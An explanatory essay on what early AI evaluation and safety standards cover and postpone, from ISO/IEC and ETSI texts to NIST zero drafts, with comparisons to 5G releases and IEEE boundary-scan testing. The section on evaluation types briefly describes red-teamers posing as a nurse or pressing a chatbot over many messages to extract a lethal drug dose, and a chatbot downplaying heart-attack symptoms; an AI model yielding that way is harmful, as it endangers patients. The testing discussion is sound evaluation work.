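# What early AI safety and evaluation standards cover and what they postpone

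## What is an AI evaluation standard?

An AI evaluation standard is a published, agreed document that sets common rules for testing an artificial intelligence system, or for describing, reporting and judging the results. Engineers have used such standards for decades in software, electrical equipment and computer chips. The first standards for AI systems that hold conversations, write code and operate other software appeared between 2024 and 2026. They cover some kinds of testing and leave others to later versions or separate documents. How much these omissions matter depends on what a person may claim after following the standard, which varies with the kind of standard.

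Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers health questions and wants to show a hospital that the chatbot rarely gives harmful advice. Five kinds of document might help.

### Five kinds of document

A vocabulary standard defines terms. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It establishes AI terminology as a base for other standards and for communication between interested parties. If the company and the hospital both use it, they mean the same thing by "AI system", but the hospital learns nothing from it about the advice.

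A test-method standard describes how to measure something, without necessarily setting an acceptable result. Under a test method for medical advice, the company might put 1,000 fixed questions to the chatbot and have doctors mark every answer. It could then claim that it followed the agreed procedure and that the doctors marked 12 answers as harmful, but the method might not settle whether 12 is too many. Most of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing, is of this kind. It adapts an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its clauses cover test processes, types of test, ways of designing tests and measures of coverage, and no clause heading concerns an acceptable result.

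Reporting rules specify what a tester must disclose: the version of the chatbot, the questions, who marked the answers, and how uncertain the result is. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 partly does this for software in general by providing templates for test documentation. A company that follows a reporting rule can claim that outsiders have what they need to check its work, but a poor test would also satisfy the rule if it were fully reported. Such rules are still needed. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that reports of model performance often lack key details required to assess validity. They write for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

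A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI, and ISO describes it as a set of requirements for any entity that develops, provides or uses AI-based products or services. A certified company can claim to have an orderly way of identifying and handling risks, including medical ones. Two companies with the same certificate could still run chatbots that give harmful advice at very different rates.

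Only a performance threshold lets the company claim that its chatbot is good enough, and that claim applies only to a named test and a named limit. A limit of one harmful answer in 1,000, for example, requires somebody to decide that this much harm is tolerable, which measurement alone cannot settle. The limit also affects how many questions the test needs. If doctors find no harmful answers to *n* questions drawn at random from real use, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. With no harmful answers to 1,000 questions, the rate could therefore still be about three in 1,000. The company would need around 3,000 answers, none of them harmful, to support its claim.

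A single document can mix these kinds, and often a threshold in one document relies on a test method in another.

### Who writes them, and how they acquire force

A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has approved under published rules for comment and voting. ISO and IEC do their AI work in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, where national standards bodies send experts and cast votes. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected at its April 2026 plenary meeting, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, also publishes formal standards, as do three European organisations: CEN (general), CENELEC (electrical) and ETSI (telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, which can adopt an international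 text instead of writing its own. In November 2025 it opened the enquiry on CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a draft European adoption of the management-system standard.

The type of ISO/IEC document also matters. International Standards have the strictest approval rules (ISO/IEC, 2026). In the main ballot, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. A committee may choose a Technical Specification (the "TS" in TS 42119-2) when the subject is still under development, and this can still contain requirements. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts six years at most. A Technical Report contains no requirements. The chatbot company might find the worked case on generating clinical pathways in the Technical Report TR 42106 (ISO/IEC, 2026) useful, but it could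 not claim to conform to the report.

Public announcements tend to blur these labels. Enterprise Singapore announced Singapore's proposal on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as a new international standard, but ISO/IEC list it as a Technical Specification. As of June 2026, it was in early drafting.

Other documents in this field are not formal standards, even if they are widely used. NIST mostly issues official guidance, such as NIST AI 800-2, its guidelines on benchmark evaluation. Industry consortia publish benchmarks and briefing papers, and research groups publish benchmarks and proposals for what a standard should contain.

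Nearly all AI evaluation standards are voluntary when published, but buyers, insurers and governments can require compliance with them. A hospital may write a standard into its purchase contract, so that departing from it becomes a breach. A government department may accept bids only from certified suppliers, and an insurer may ask for a certificate before it covers claims over an AI system's bad advice. Legislators and regulators can also give a standard legal effect. In the European Union, for example, compliance with certain standards creates a presumption of compliance with the law. ISO reminds reviewers on the cover of its drafts that national regulations may one day refer to the text.

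Certification connects many of these arrangements. An outside auditor checks the company against the standard and issues a certificate. The auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, including how to calculate audit time.

### How to read a standard

The scope clause, usually the first clause, sets out what the document applies to and sometimes what it excludes. The short scope clause in TS 42119-2 limits the document to requirements and guidance on applying the 29119 software-testing series to AI systems, using risk to decide which tests suit which system. It doesn't mention medical advice or any other particular harm, so the tester has to identify those risks.

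A few easily missed words often determine what a standard excludes. The planned 42119-8 covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems. That includes a chatbot when a patient types a question and reads the reply, but apparently not when the patient sends it a photograph of a rash or talks to it over the phone.

The document's normative text contains its provisions, which are requirements, recommendations and permissions. ISO/IEC mark requirements with "shall", and anyone who claims to conform must meet them. Informative text explains and illustrates, and a user may ignore it. All three annexes of TS 42119-2 are informative, including the one with an example risk assessment, so the company could carry out its own risk assessment differently and still conform.

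A standard can also import requirements from other documents through its normative references. TS 42119-2 has two, which are the parts of the 29119 software-testing series on test processes and test documentation. Its introduction also explains the part on test design techniques, but that part is not a normative reference. Neither reference is dated, so the latest edition applies, and a change to the 29119 series can alter what AI testers have to do even if TS 42119-2 itself stays the same.

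A committee can revise, amend or correct a standard after its first release. A revision reopens the whole text and leads to a new edition. An amendment changes only part of the text, and under the ISO/IEC rules the rest is not open for comments. After two amendments, a third change requires a new edition. A correction can only fix errors and ambiguities, not update outdated text. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree before a revision or amendment can widen the standard's scope.

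The vocabulary standard shows how long updates can take. ISO/IEC published it in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and it did not define "generative AI", "large language model" or "prompt". A draft amendment (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds all three, along with a short passage on AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems in line with human values and expectations. Voting closed in November 2025, and the European version is planned for March 2027, nearly five years after the original standard.

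A new part is a separate document in the same series, with its own scope clause, proposal and vote. ISO/IEC chose to use separate parts for AI testing. Part 2 is the overview, and part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. ISO/IEC were completing production of part 3 in June 2026. They registered part 7 as a project in April 2025 and plan to include guidance on red teaming in it. A company that conforms to part 2 has therefore made no claim about part 7, although the two parts share a standard number and most of a title.

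### The main types of AI evaluation

Scope clauses for AI testing depend heavily on a distinction between types of test. In an automated benchmark evaluation, a model is given a fixed set of tasks and software, often another model, scores its answers. This kind of test is cheap to repeat and can be used to compare models with each other and over time. The test with 1,000 health questions would be an automated benchmark evaluation if software replaced the doctors who score the answers.

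Red teaming is adversarial testing that looks for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. A red team might pose as a nurse to get a chatbot to state the lethal dose of a drug, or press it repeatedly over twenty messages until it complies. Red teaming is good at finding problems that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark, but less good at measuring how common they are.

In an agentic evaluation, the system uses tools and acts over many steps. If the hospital lets the chatbot read patient records and order prescriptions, the tester has to examine the whole sequence of actions, because replies that each look sensible can still lead to a dangerous prescription.

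A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can. A chatbot may be able to recognise the signs of a heart attack but play them down when a user insists that it is only indigestion, which a test of medical knowledge would miss.

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. For the chatbot, researchers could randomly divide patients into two groups, give one the chatbot and the other a search engine, and compare how often each group correctly decides to seek emergency care. Researchers can use the same design to study misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives an example in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in which two groups attempt steps in synthesizing a pathogen, one with an advanced model and one with only web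 search. The difference between their results indicates how much risk the model adds. The taxonomy includes benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, but has no category for agentic or propensity evaluation.

Any of these types of test can go wrong if capability elicitation is weak. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. If a tester asks the chatbot once, in plain words, how to poison someone undetectably, and it refuses, the refusal may reflect its safeguards, and a more persistent user may still be able to get the information. For this reason the Frontier Model Forum separates maximal capability evaluations, run before safeguards are added, from safeguard evaluations, run afterwards. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers may retrain the model on further examples, rework the prompts and add software around it. The Forum wants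 them to keep a specific threat in mind, rather than an adversary with unlimited resources. This leaves much to judgement, and two laboratories that put in different amounts of effort can report different abilities for the same model.

A separate issue is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that records accuracy on maths problems, which people then cite as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Similarly, a chatbot's high score on medical exam questions shows that it can answer exam questions, but may be poor evidence of how well it handles patients, who leave out symptoms, misremember their medicines and ask about the wrong thing. Better elicitation would not fix this, because a tester can get a model's best performance on a test that measures the wrong thing.

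### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to what is in scope, under the conditions of the test. Readers may take it for a verdict on safety, and the people who sell testing and certification sometimes encourage them to. In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), SGS, a large inspection and certification company, credits the series with "ensuring [AI systems] are reliable, safe and trustworthy". At that point ISO/IEC had published only the overview, and SGS listed the parts on red teaming and generative AI as under development. In late August 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, still listed the red-teaming part as a project in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. One piece of marketing is weak evidence of how buyers in general read such claims, but Keller and colleagues find that some people who report test results also generalise them beyond the test setting without justification.

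*ISO 42001 FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is worded more carefully. It describes AWS's certificate as covering its AI management process "over a specified scope of services". A customer who reads this closely will know to ask which services are covered, and will not expect the certificate to show how well any of them performs.

The hospital is in a harder position if it sees only a brochure's claim that the chatbot has passed a recognised test. The test may have consisted of typed questions in English, one at a time. The hospital's patients also write in Spanish, send photographs and return the next day with follow-up questions, and the hospital has since allowed the chatbot to book appointments. The claim would be true but would give the hospital no evidence about any of those uses.

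## How do standards bodies decide what goes into a first release?

Committees usually decide what goes into a first release in stages, when members propose the work, while experts draft it, and at each ballot. Suppose somebody proposes an international standard for testing health chatbots like the hospital's, covering four kinds of use: single typed questions, conversations lasting several days, photographs of symptoms, and chatbots that order prescriptions. Nearly everyone agrees on how to test single questions. Laboratories disagree about how to test long conversations and photographs, and nobody has a method for testing prescription orders that a second laboratory could repeat.

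### From proposal to publication at ISO/IEC

A committee can begin by registering an idea as a preliminary work item. ISO/IEC offer this stage partly for emerging technologies that are too immature for target dates. The committee could keep prescriptions at this stage while it works on typed questions. An item that doesn't reach the proposal stage within 24 months automatically drops off the work programme.

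A formal proposal needs a justification, a project leader and at least an outline of a draft. National bodies then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and at least five of them must also promise experts, or at least four if the committee has fewer than 17 participating members. A proposal with a large majority can still fail because too few countries have experts to send. Sponsors therefore have a reason to narrow the scope before the vote, since a disputed item may lose them votes and an immature one may attract few experts.

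Experts in a working group write the first drafts. Expanding the scope now takes a two-thirds vote of the committee. The committee can also split the project, so that photographs become a separate part with its own timetable. The parts must stay within the scope members originally approved, and anything beyond it needs a new proposal. The committee can recombine the parts, but only before the final ballot.

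The draft then goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks, and the committee has to answer every comment it receives. The committee may go through several drafts before the chair judges that there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity, and under the rules sustained opposition is not a veto. But the committee's leaders have to try in good faith to resolve that opposition, and dropping the disputed clause is often the quickest way.

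The drafters can take a gentler approach by changing "shall" to "should", which turns a requirement into a recommendation, or by moving the text to an informative annex. If they put a suggested procedure for long conversations in such an annex, nobody would have to use it, but a laboratory could try it and the committee could learn from the results.

When the committee can't settle the technical issues in time, it may publish a Technical Specification while it waits for agreement on a full standard. Under the normal periods, voting and consultation for a full standard take at least 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the main ballot (the enquiry) and six for the final ballot. For a Technical Specification, they take 20 weeks, with 12 for the proposal and eight for a single ballot on the draft. Neither total includes drafting time.

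At the enquiry stage, a national body that votes no must give technical reasons. If the draft passes, the working group can still make technical changes and send it to a final ballot, or circulate it once more for an eight-week vote. If it fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a draft Technical Specification or cancel the project. Nobody can make technical changes during the six-week final ballot. ISO/IEC mark comments "noted for future consideration" and keep them for the next review. If a laboratory discovers during this ballot that a test in the draft misses a dangerous kind of advice, the fix has to wait for a later edition, unless enough members vote the draft down.

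The committee must review a first edition within five years. It may then confirm the text unchanged, for up to 12 years at a time. The committee can use a review to address what it left out, but it is not required to.

### The IEEE route

An IEEE standard starts with a project authorisation request, a short form that states the standard's scope, purpose and need. A committee on new standards examines the form, and the IEEE Standards Association's board approves it. Under the *IEEE SA Standards Board Operations Manual*, an authorisation normally lasts about four years. The working group must keep its draft within the approved scope or ask the board to change it. Much like the ISO/IEC proposal vote, the form therefore limits what the standard can cover from an early stage.

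At IEEE, a group of interested individuals or companies votes on the draft, rather than national bodies. At least 75 percent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 percent of those who vote yes or no must approve. The working group then answers the comments and recirculates the draft with its changes and the unresolved objections, so that voters can reconsider. In later rounds, the group may defer a new comment on unchanged text to a future revision. IEEE 1149.1, the standard for test circuitry at a chip's pins, has gone through this process several times.

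IEEE also publishes less strict types of document for immature material. A recommended practice describes what users should do, and a guide mostly sets out options. Users can apply a trial-use standard for a limited period and report problems before IEEE adopts it in full. A working group with a plausible but barely tested method for long conversations could publish it as a trial-use standard.

### What decides whether an item goes in

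Agreement carries the most weight because ballots measure it directly. It is easily confused with technical maturity, but a committee can have either without the other. Every expert on the chatbot committee might agree that prescriptions need testing, but they would have nothing to put in the standard if no workable test existed. A method can also work well but divide the committee because it favours one company's product.

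An item must also be testable, meaning that two laboratories following the text get much the same result. ISO/IEC allow extra time for laboratories to check this. A project faces automatic cancellation if it hasn't reached the final ballot after 36 months, but months spent on trials between laboratories don't count. Two laboratories can send the same 1,000 typed questions to the same chatbot and compare their counts of harmful answers. But in long conversations, much depends on who plays the patient, so the counts may differ for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

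Standards bodies judge demand for a project partly by whether members promise experts to work on it. In practice, this favours topics that matter to organisations with staff to spare. Committees are also supposed to check regularly that a project is still relevant to the market. If it would finish so late that companies would adopt another solution, then under the rules the committee should cancel it or turn it into another kind of document.

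Other items go in because later work depends on them. Testers need agreed terms before they can agree on a measure, and a basic test procedure before they can extend that procedure to photographs. When ISO/IEC committees set target dates, they must give priority to standards that other standards will rely on, and the highest priority to projects with a significant effect on international trade. The rule doesn't list severity of harm as a reason for priority, though committees may still consider it. An item can matter greatly for safety and still do badly on agreement, maturity, testability and demand.

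The deadline forces committees to act on these judgements. ISO/IEC allow one extension of up to 12 months beyond the 36-month limit, and they cancel a project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage by six months before its limit. A chair with an agreed section on typed questions and an unfinished one on photographs may have to choose between publishing the agreed section alone and losing both.

### 5G and the work left to Release 16

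Mobile-phone standards are one example of planned deferral. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), made up of seven telecoms standards organisations, issues its specifications in numbered releases, such as Release 15, the first for 5G. At a set point it "freezes" a release, after which it corrects the text but adds no new functions.

One of the promised uses of 5G was ultra-reliable low-latency communication, which means radio links that almost never fail and respond within about a millisecond. Factories could use these links to control machines. Nokia Bell Labs' *5G Evolution White Paper* describes mobile broadband as the main focus of Release 15, and ultra-reliable links and industrial uses as the focus of Release 16.

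However, Release 15 already contained much of the groundwork. According to *An overview of physical layer design*, 3GPP finished that release's work on the radio layer in December 2017, including transmissions shorter than a normal time slot and radio resources reserved for a device in advance. 3GPP's *Release 16 Description* (2022) calls this "basic support". Release 16 aimed at tighter requirements, with failure rates as low as one in a million and delays of half a millisecond to a millisecond. Its additions included a way to measure delays between the device and the core network, and redundant transmission, with the network sending copies of the same data along two separate paths so that the message arrives even if one fails.

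So 3GPP left out the demanding version of a feature and kept a simple one. Engineers could build on the first release, but the label "5G" became harder to interpret. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP Release 16 5G NR Enhancements for URLLC in the RAN* (2023), a blog post from IEEE's communications society, argues that 5G needed the Release 16 radio enhancements to meet the International Telecommunication Union's minimum requirements for ultra-reliable, low-latency communication (URLLC). If that is right, a factory owner who bought Release 15 equipment for machine control got a 5G product without the performance they had read about.

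According to the same post, 3GPP froze Release 16 in July 2020 with the two main work items on ultra-reliable links incomplete. 3GPP's description of the release, in a version dated January 2022, includes both. The two accounts are compatible if the working groups finished the items after the freeze, but they suggest that a freeze date is a poor guide to what is ready.

Work continued in Release 17, but the schedule limited its scope. With two meetings left before the radio group's deadline at the end of 2021, companies were still making proposals on several topics, including how a device should prioritise its own overlapping transmissions. The group's chair, who worked for Samsung, collected the proposals in 3GPP's *Summary of email discussion* so that members could decide how to proceed.

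3GPP finished most of the deferred work, probably in part because each piece had a number, a responsible group and a company backing it. Huawei led the main items on ultra-reliable links, and Nokia led the one on industrial uses. But the Release 16 list marks two related studies, on low delay and high reliability in the older 4G core network, as "stopped".

### ETSI's security baseline for AI

ETSI took a different route with AI security by first publishing a Technical Specification, in April 2025. It then put the specification through a three-month approval procedure starting in September, which brought in comments from the standards bodies of over 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December and announced it in January 2026 as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).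 Users therefore had a text about eight months before the full standard was ready.

The ETSI standard sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Its clause on testing uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers "shall" ensure that a released system has been tested as part of a security assessment. They and the system's operators "should" use independent security testers, and developers "should" also check whether outputs let users reverse-engineer hidden parts of the model. A developer that tests only with its own staff therefore departs from a recommendation but can still meet the requirement. The clause gives no test procedure or pass mark. ETSI put guidance on assessing conformity in a separate specification. Its implementation guide gives worked cases, including a hospital chatbot for health advice and appointments.

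The standard covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, but ETSI left the details of applying it to generative AI for another document. When it announced the standard, ETSI (2026) described a forthcoming Technical Report on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. The report, ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), is dated January 2026, so the delay was short. It is still a weaker type of document than the standard, because its list of defined verbs includes "should" and "may" but omits "shall". A developer can therefore disregard its advice on deepfakes without breaking any requirement.

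Part of this split reflects scope more than timing. EN 304 223 is about protecting AI systems from attack, and a system can produce a convincing deepfake without being attacked, so a security committee has a fair reason to treat deepfakes separately. But a buyer who sees a European Standard covering generative AI may not notice the difference, and ETSI's announcement did little to help. In it, the committee's chair said that the work lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy and secure by design. The standard itself warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers and operators apply controls.

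### NIST's attempt to start further along

In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up standards development by drafting text before the formal procedure begins. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are thorough early drafts that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards body. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, writes in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the project responds to demand for some standards as soon as possible and for expertise from a much wider range of contributors than usual. These aims are in tension because involving more contributors usually takes more time.

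In its pilot, NIST asks for topic suggestions and publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it selects. It then writes a draft, revises it after comments and submits it as a proposal for formal standardisation. It wants topics that have clear limits, are mature enough to standardise and don't duplicate existing projects. It chose two from a longer list: documentation of models and data, and testing. Terminology for AI system designs and technical measures against synthetic content stayed on the list, and NIST may return to them if it extends the pilot.

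The documentation draft is the furthest along. NIST released Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, as an initial public draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. It lists the information developers should or could publish about a model or dataset. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms that this was the first document in the pilot, which had by then run for about 16 months. For testing, NIST had released only an outline by the end of July. The planned draft will give organisations a general framework for setting objectives and choosing tests, and won't focus on specific methods. The hospital could use it to decide what it needs to know about its chatbot, but would have to find the tests elsewhere.

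It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. NIST had not yet submitted either text to a standards body, and it expects that any body that accepts one will probably still change it. At ISO/IEC, a good draft could shorten the working group's job and perhaps let the committee skip a round of comments. The proposal vote, the enquiry and any final ballot would still take up to 30 weeks. Zero drafts may do more to build agreement than to save time, if people who would have objected at the ballot raise their objections with NIST first.

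### The economics of publishing early

Economists have mostly studied this problem with compatibility standards, where a design becomes more valuable as more people use it. Such a design can last long after something better appears. Paul David made this argument famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), arguing that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and offices bought machines to suit them, so nobody gained by changing alone. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the evidence for a better rival keyboard was weak. An old standard that survives may therefore simply be good enough.

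The mechanism doesn't depend on keyboards, however. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that firms unsure of each other's preferences can stay with an old standard even when they would all be better off switching. Economists call this excess inertia.

A test method can become hard to replace once people have built up records with it. If the chatbot standard specifies a set of 1,000 typed questions, companies will accumulate years of results on those questions, and hospitals will write the scores into contracts. A new edition with long conversations would be a better test, but its results couldn't be compared with those from earlier years, and companies with good scores would have reason to resist it. Developers might also tune their products to the old questions. A committee is more likely to standardize the wrong thing when it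 knows little about the subject.

Waiting to publish a standard also causes problems. Without a common method, a hospital comparing five chatbots may receive five reports, each based on a different test chosen by the seller. The hospital can then pay for its own tests or guess. Waiting may not prevent lock-in either, because buyers may settle on a large developer's test or a popular benchmark. A missed deadline can also disrupt a law that relies on the standard, as has happened with AI in Europe.

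In a later model, *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compared a committee with a race in which one firm moves first and others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to produce a single standard, and it performed better even after they accounted for losses from delay. Combining the two approaches worked better still. Because the model concerns a choice between ready-made technologies, it offers more support for using committees than for waiting until immature methods are ready.

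Commercial disputes also slow committees down. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He linked a slowdown in its output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial. If the same holds for AI, committees could save the most time by leaving out items on which companies have money at stake, even if those items are technically simple.

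A committee cannot use any of this to determine how much harm a standard will prevent. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. She also notes that AI standards will often lag behind the products they cover, particularly in generative AI. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

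### A worked example

Suppose a full standard for health chatbots would prevent 100 units of harm a year, and a core covering only typed questions would prevent 60. The committee can either publish the core at month 12 and the rest at month 36, or publish everything at month 30. It compares the two plans over 60 months.

Under the staged plan, the core applies alone for two years and prevents 120 units. The full standard then applies for another two years and prevents 200, for a total of 320. The single release applies for two and a half years and prevents 250. If the committee publishes the core and never finishes the rest, the core applies for four years and prevents 240.

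The staged plan therefore comes out 70 units ahead if the second release arrives on time and 10 units behind if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it arrives on time, the staged plan's expected total is 240 + 80*p*, which exceeds the single release's 250 when *p* is above one in eight. This assumes that the single release comes out on schedule. If it is about five weeks late, the core matches it even without the second release.

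These odds depend heavily on the 60-month period. Over 120 months, the staged plan prevents 820 units, the single release 750 and the core alone 540, so the committee would need a 75 percent chance of finishing the second release for staging to match the single release. Over periods shorter than 57 months, the core alone beats the single release. A committee that expects its methods to go out of date quickly therefore has good reason to publish early. If the text may stay in force for a decade, the committee should worry more about whether the second release will be finished, and it can take steps to make that more likely.

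The core could also do harm if hospitals treat a pass on typed questions as proof that a chatbot is safe in general. They might stop checking its replies to photographs, or let it order prescriptions sooner than they otherwise would. Suppose this causes *f* extra units of harm a year until the full standard appears. The staged plan then loses 2*f* over its two years with only the core, and the core alone loses 4*f* over its four years.

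| Extra harm per year from false reassurance | Staged plan, second release arrives | Core alone, second release never arrives | Chance of a second release needed to match the single release (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 240 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 50% |
| 20 | 280 | 160 | 75% |
| 35 | 250 | 100 | 100% |

If false reassurance causes 10 units of harm a year, it cancels only a sixth of the core's benefit, but the committee now needs a one in two chance of finishing the second release for staging to match the single release, up from one in eight. At 35 units, staging only matches the single release even if the second release is certain to arrive, although the core still prevents more harm than it causes. A committee that wants to publish early therefore has to consider what hospitals will believe about the core as well as what the core can test.

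## How did hardware test standards grow from release to release?

Electronics engineers have decades of experience publishing a core standard first and extending it later. A well-documented case is IEEE 1149.1, the standard for boundary scan, which is test circuitry at a chip's pins. Engineers usually call it JTAG, after the Joint Test Action Group that drafted it. Since 1990 IEEE has published three editions of the standard and two amendments, and other working groups have written separate standards for much of what the core left out.

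### The board-testing problem

A circuit board carries chips joined by thin copper tracks, and a single bad solder joint can ruin it. In the early 1980s, factories checked these connections with a "bed of nails", a fixture of spring-loaded pins pressed against the board. The tester put a voltage on one end of a connection and measured it at the other. This worked because the legs of most chips went through the board and left solder joints that a pin could touch.

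Manufacturers then began to mount chips on the surface of the board. The chips covered their own contact points, and probes could reach these only if designers gave up board space for extra test points, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *IEEE 1149 Boundary Scan Test*. Fixtures became much more expensive and less reliable, according to the textbook *Digital Circuit Design with an Introduction to CPLDs and FPGAs*.

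IEEE (2001) sets three goals for testing a board, which are to confirm that each chip works, that the chips are correctly connected, and that the finished product works as intended. Boundary scan helps test the chips and the connections. The finished product still needs a separate functional test, as IEEE acknowledges in the standard's overview. Two working chips that are correctly connected can still fail to work together, for instance if one sends data faster than the other can accept it.

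### How boundary scan works

In boundary scan, the designer builds probes into the chip by adding a small storage cell next to each signal pin. The cell lets the signal through in normal use, but in test mode it can force a value onto an output pin or record the value at an input pin. The cells form a chain called the boundary register. Each clock tick moves every bit one place along the chain, so a tester can fill or empty it through one wire at each end.

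The chip needs four extra pins for its test access port: data in, data out, clock and mode. A fifth pin, for reset, is optional. The mode signal steers a 16-state controller, which changes state or stays in the same one at each clock tick. Some states load an instruction, and others shift or apply test data. The chips on a board can share the clock and mode wires, while each chip's data output feeds the next chip's data input.

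Suppose a tester wants to check eight wires that run from chip A to chip B.

1. The tester loads an instruction called PRELOAD and shifts the first pattern of 0s and 1s into the boundary cells. The chips go on working normally.
2. It loads another instruction, EXTEST. Chip A's output cells take over its pins and put the pattern on the eight wires.
3. Chip B's input cells record what arrives.
4. The tester shifts the recorded bits out and compares them with the pattern. At the same time it shifts in the next pattern, while a second storage element in each output cell holds the old values steady.

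If chip A sent 10110010 and chip B recorded 10100010, the fourth wire failed to carry a 1. Chips that aren't involved in the test can switch to a one-bit bypass register, which keeps the chain short. An engineer can also use the cells to record signals while the board is running, without disturbing it.

### Why engineers can calculate coverage

IEEE 1149.1 specifies the circuitry and leaves the choice of test patterns to the engineer. The theory behind that choice is older than the standard. William Kautz showed in *Testing for Faults in Wiring Networks* (1974) how few patterns are needed to detect short circuits, and Goel and McMahon extended the method to stuck connections in *Electronic Chip-in-Place Test* (1982).

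The calculation starts from a fault model, an agreed list of the ways a device can fail. Here the device is the board's wiring, which consists of nets. A net is a set of pins that should connect to each other and to nothing else. The model contains two kinds of fault, shorts, in which two or more nets touch, and stuck connections, in which the receiving end always reads 0 or always reads 1, perhaps because a joint has broken.

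The engineer gives each net its own binary number and sends it one digit per pattern. Two shorted nets always carry the same value, but their numbers differ in at least one digit, so in at least one pattern one of them must give a wrong reading. A stuck connection reads all 0s or all 1s, so the engineer doesn't use those two numbers. With *p* patterns there are 2^*p* possible numbers, which leaves 2^*p* − 2 to use. *N* nets therefore need log2(*N* + 2) patterns, rounded up.

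Nine patterns give 510 usable numbers, too few for 1,000 nets, but ten give 1,022. Ten patterns can therefore detect all 499,500 possible shorts between two nets, and any net stuck at 0 or 1. A board with 10,000 nets needs only 14 patterns.

A board with four nets needs three test patterns. The table assumes that two shorted nets both read as 1 when they are driven to different values, and that the input at a broken joint reads as 1.

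| Net | Number sent | Received if A and B touch | Received if D is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 001 | 011 | 001 |
| B | 010 | 011 | 010 |
| C | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 111 |

When A and B touch, the test shows that something is wrong with both. But C also reads 011, as it should, so the test doesn't show whether C is part of the short. To locate the fault, an engineer can also send the opposite of each pattern, as Paul Wagner proposed in *Interconnect Testing with Boundary Scan* (1987). Testing 1,000 nets this way takes 20 patterns.

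If 100 of the 1,000 nets end at chips without boundary scan, the tester has full access to the other 900. It is certain to detect 404,550 of the possible two-net shorts, or 81 percent, and may miss the rest.

All these percentages are measured against the faults listed in the fault model. A test can cover 100 percent of them and still miss a joint that conducts when cold and fails when warm, or a connection that works but responds too slowly, because neither fault is on the list.

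### The 1990 core and its description language

European engineers began developing a proposal in 1985, and North Americans joined them the next year. In 1988 they offered it to an IEEE committee that was already developing a family of test standards. IEEE approved the first release in February 1990 and published it in May (IEEE, 1990). The release covered digital chips and the digital parts of mixed chips. It required every compliant chip to support a minimum set of instructions and defined some optional ones.

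The first release listed what a chip's designer had to document, but it had no common format for describing the chip to test software. Kenneth Parker, one of the engineers who worked on the standard, argues in *Boundary-Scan Description Language (BSDL)* that the list was not enough, because software can't read specifications that designers write in their own ways, and people leave items out and make mistakes. Without a common format, a test engineer might have to copy the order of hundreds of cells from a data sheet by hand.

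Parker and Stig Oresjo proposed a description language in 1990, the year the core standard came out. IEEE approved it in September 1994 and published it as an amendment the following March (IEEE, 1995). The language was in an informative annex, so chipmakers could ignore it. IEEE made it compulsory in the 2001 edition, citing its widespread acceptance. Chipmakers had had years to try it by then, so IEEE was requiring something many of them already used. Semiconductor Engineering gives 2001 as the year the language joined the standard, but that is the year it became compulsory.

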